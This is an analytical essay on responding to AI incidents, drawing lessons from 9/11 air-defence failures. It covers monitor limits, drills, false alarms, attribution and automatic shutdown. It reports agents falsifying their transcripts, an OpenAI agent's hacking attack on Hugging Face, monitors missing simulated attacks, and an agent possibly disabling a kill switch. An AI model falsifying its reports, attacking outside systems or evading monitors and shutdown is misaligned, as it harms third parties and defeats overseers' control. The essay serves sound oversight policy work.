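Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful, but it is a bit like tracking a plane by its transponder, because it depends on the agent continuing to broadcast what it is doing. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says it is expanding monitoring that also covers network traffic and logins, which is closer to primary radar because it depends less on the agent's cooperation.

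Automated monitoring still misses a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic tested its monitor against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the figures don't show how often the monitor would miss an ordinary failure.

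AI agents also don't fit the categories offices use to sort incidents. OpenAI first handled the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models' own behavior had driven it, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Services Australia likewise told its cyber colleagues first. On September 19, someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute and was told it had not.

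### Drills

NORAD's hijacking exercises left out Washington's part in the decision. A useful AI drill would have to include the people who are hard to reach. In Australia, that would have meant sending a fake notice to the public inbox on a weekend and timing how long it took to reach a minister.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses an engineering method to analyze AI hazards and suggests how to write more realistic scenarios. The method requires a company to work out in detail how its controls could fail. If companies shared those scenarios with governments, officials could use them in response plans and tabletop exercises.

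Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that OpenAI's early framework for handling dangerous capabilities promised regular safety drills. The company's technical report does not mention the drills, so it leaves unclear whether they covered anything like the events of July.

The evidence for drills is the weakest of the four. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise exposed the need for an order from the top, but the hijacking procedure in 2001 still had no step for getting one. Somebody has to change the procedure after a drill, and a drill that only produces a report of the problems it found may falsely reassure people.

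### The cost of a false alarm

Because of false reports on September 11, the military sent fighters after American 11 when it had already crashed, and Cheney authorized an attack on an aircraft that turned out to be a medical helicopter. Making faster decisions about AI incidents requires accepting more mistakes of this kind.

Mistakenly stopping an AI system would usually do much less harm than mistakenly shooting down a plane, which nobody can reverse. Stopping OpenAI's test on June 27 would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, but the company could have restarted it the next day.

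False alarms could become a problem, though. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of agent runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a million would raise a thousand false alarms per billion runs. Staff paged that often would soon learn to dismiss alerts in a few minutes, which would make the 30-minute rule ineffective.

Shutting down a model that the public uses is the clearest exception to the idea that switching off software does not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to AI systems that escape human control, warns that containment can itself do extreme harm to society, including to people on life support. This risk grows as hospitals and utilities come to depend on AI, so a company or government that wants the power to shut a system down should know beforehand who relies on it.

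Companies may also respond to the threat of shutdown by reporting less. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses because they feared punishment or "unwarranted shutdowns". His worry is reasonable, but in the Medicare case the voluntary system took 84 days to produce an email.

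### Where the comparison fails

The FAA and NORAD were public agencies with separate tools, and either could have called the other. With AI, a private company usually has both the means to detect a problem and the means to stop it. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but only OpenAI could see which agents were responsible and stop them at the source. A government that learned of the attack on July 11 could have told Hugging Face to defend itself, but Hugging Face was already doing that. The government would then have had to work out which company could stop the agents.

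AI incidents also have no equivalent of a single airspace to close. Ben Sliney could order every plane over the United States to land, and controllers could watch them do it. The attack on Hugging Face involved computers belonging to several other organizations. There is no single plug to pull, as Axios puts it, because an AI model may run in many places at once.

Shutting down an AI model can take days, even when a company is switching off its own software on its own computers and nobody is resisting. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using that family of models. It ended training and use of the model itself on July 25, then found and shut down another version on July 29.

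Attributing AI incidents is slower too. By the time the second plane hit the World Trade Center, everyone watching knew it was an attack, and investigators had a list of passengers. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. In September, the research group Transluce reported failed hacking attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June. The group thought the attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

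A wrong guess about who was responsible could be dangerous. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese, which he thinks would have caused an international crisis. For several days in July, OpenAI had not connected the attack to its own model, and nobody outside the company could have ruled out a Chinese one.

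In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which might help in such a case by letting one government ask the other whether a company in its country was responsible. But the Chinese government could not have answered for OpenAI, and if an American official had asked OpenAI on July 14, the company would probably have said, truthfully, that it knew nothing about the incident.

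### Should shutdown be automatic?

OpenAI is building systems that would stop its agents without waiting for a person. According to The Next Web, it told two members of Congress about the work in September, and its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. People still make the decision for now, though the company is also working on ending tests automatically when the staff it pages do not respond.

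The best argument for this is that agents work through the night and can do a lot of damage in the time a committee takes to meet. Under OpenAI's current targets, half an hour could pass before staff receive an alert and another half hour before they have to act on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work in 13 hours, and a faster model might need only one hour. A pause is also easy to undo.

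The arguments against an automatic switch are mostly about its trigger. The switch relies on a monitor, and Anthropic's tests suggest that a monitor could miss half of the cleverest attacks. People might also trust the switch and watch less closely. An agent might try to disable it, or an outsider might set it off to shut down a competitor.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, and claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid license, so that withdrawing the license would stop the system. This would let governments stop a system themselves, but the countries that have such chips would need to coordinate, and engineers would have to harden the existing technology against tampering.

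A simpler option is to let more people stop things. In his essay on OpenAI's framework, Mowshowitz proposed giving each of four separate groups a button that halts everything in an emergency until someone has properly considered the matter. Sliney did something similar at Herndon when he grounded the country's flights without asking his superiors. These buttons would not have helped on June 27 unless one of the groups had been more worried than the staff on call, but a second opinion from another team would have made that more likely.

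The case for automatic shutdown is strong in companies' internal tests, because few people depend on the system and a mistaken stop does little harm. For systems that hospitals or utilities rely on, the decision should stay with a person who knows what else would stop working and has a deadline for deciding. A government power to order a shutdown would need the same care. To avoid Marr's predicament, an official with emergency authority over AI systems would need to know in advance which system to stop, which company to call and what evidence would justify a shutdown.
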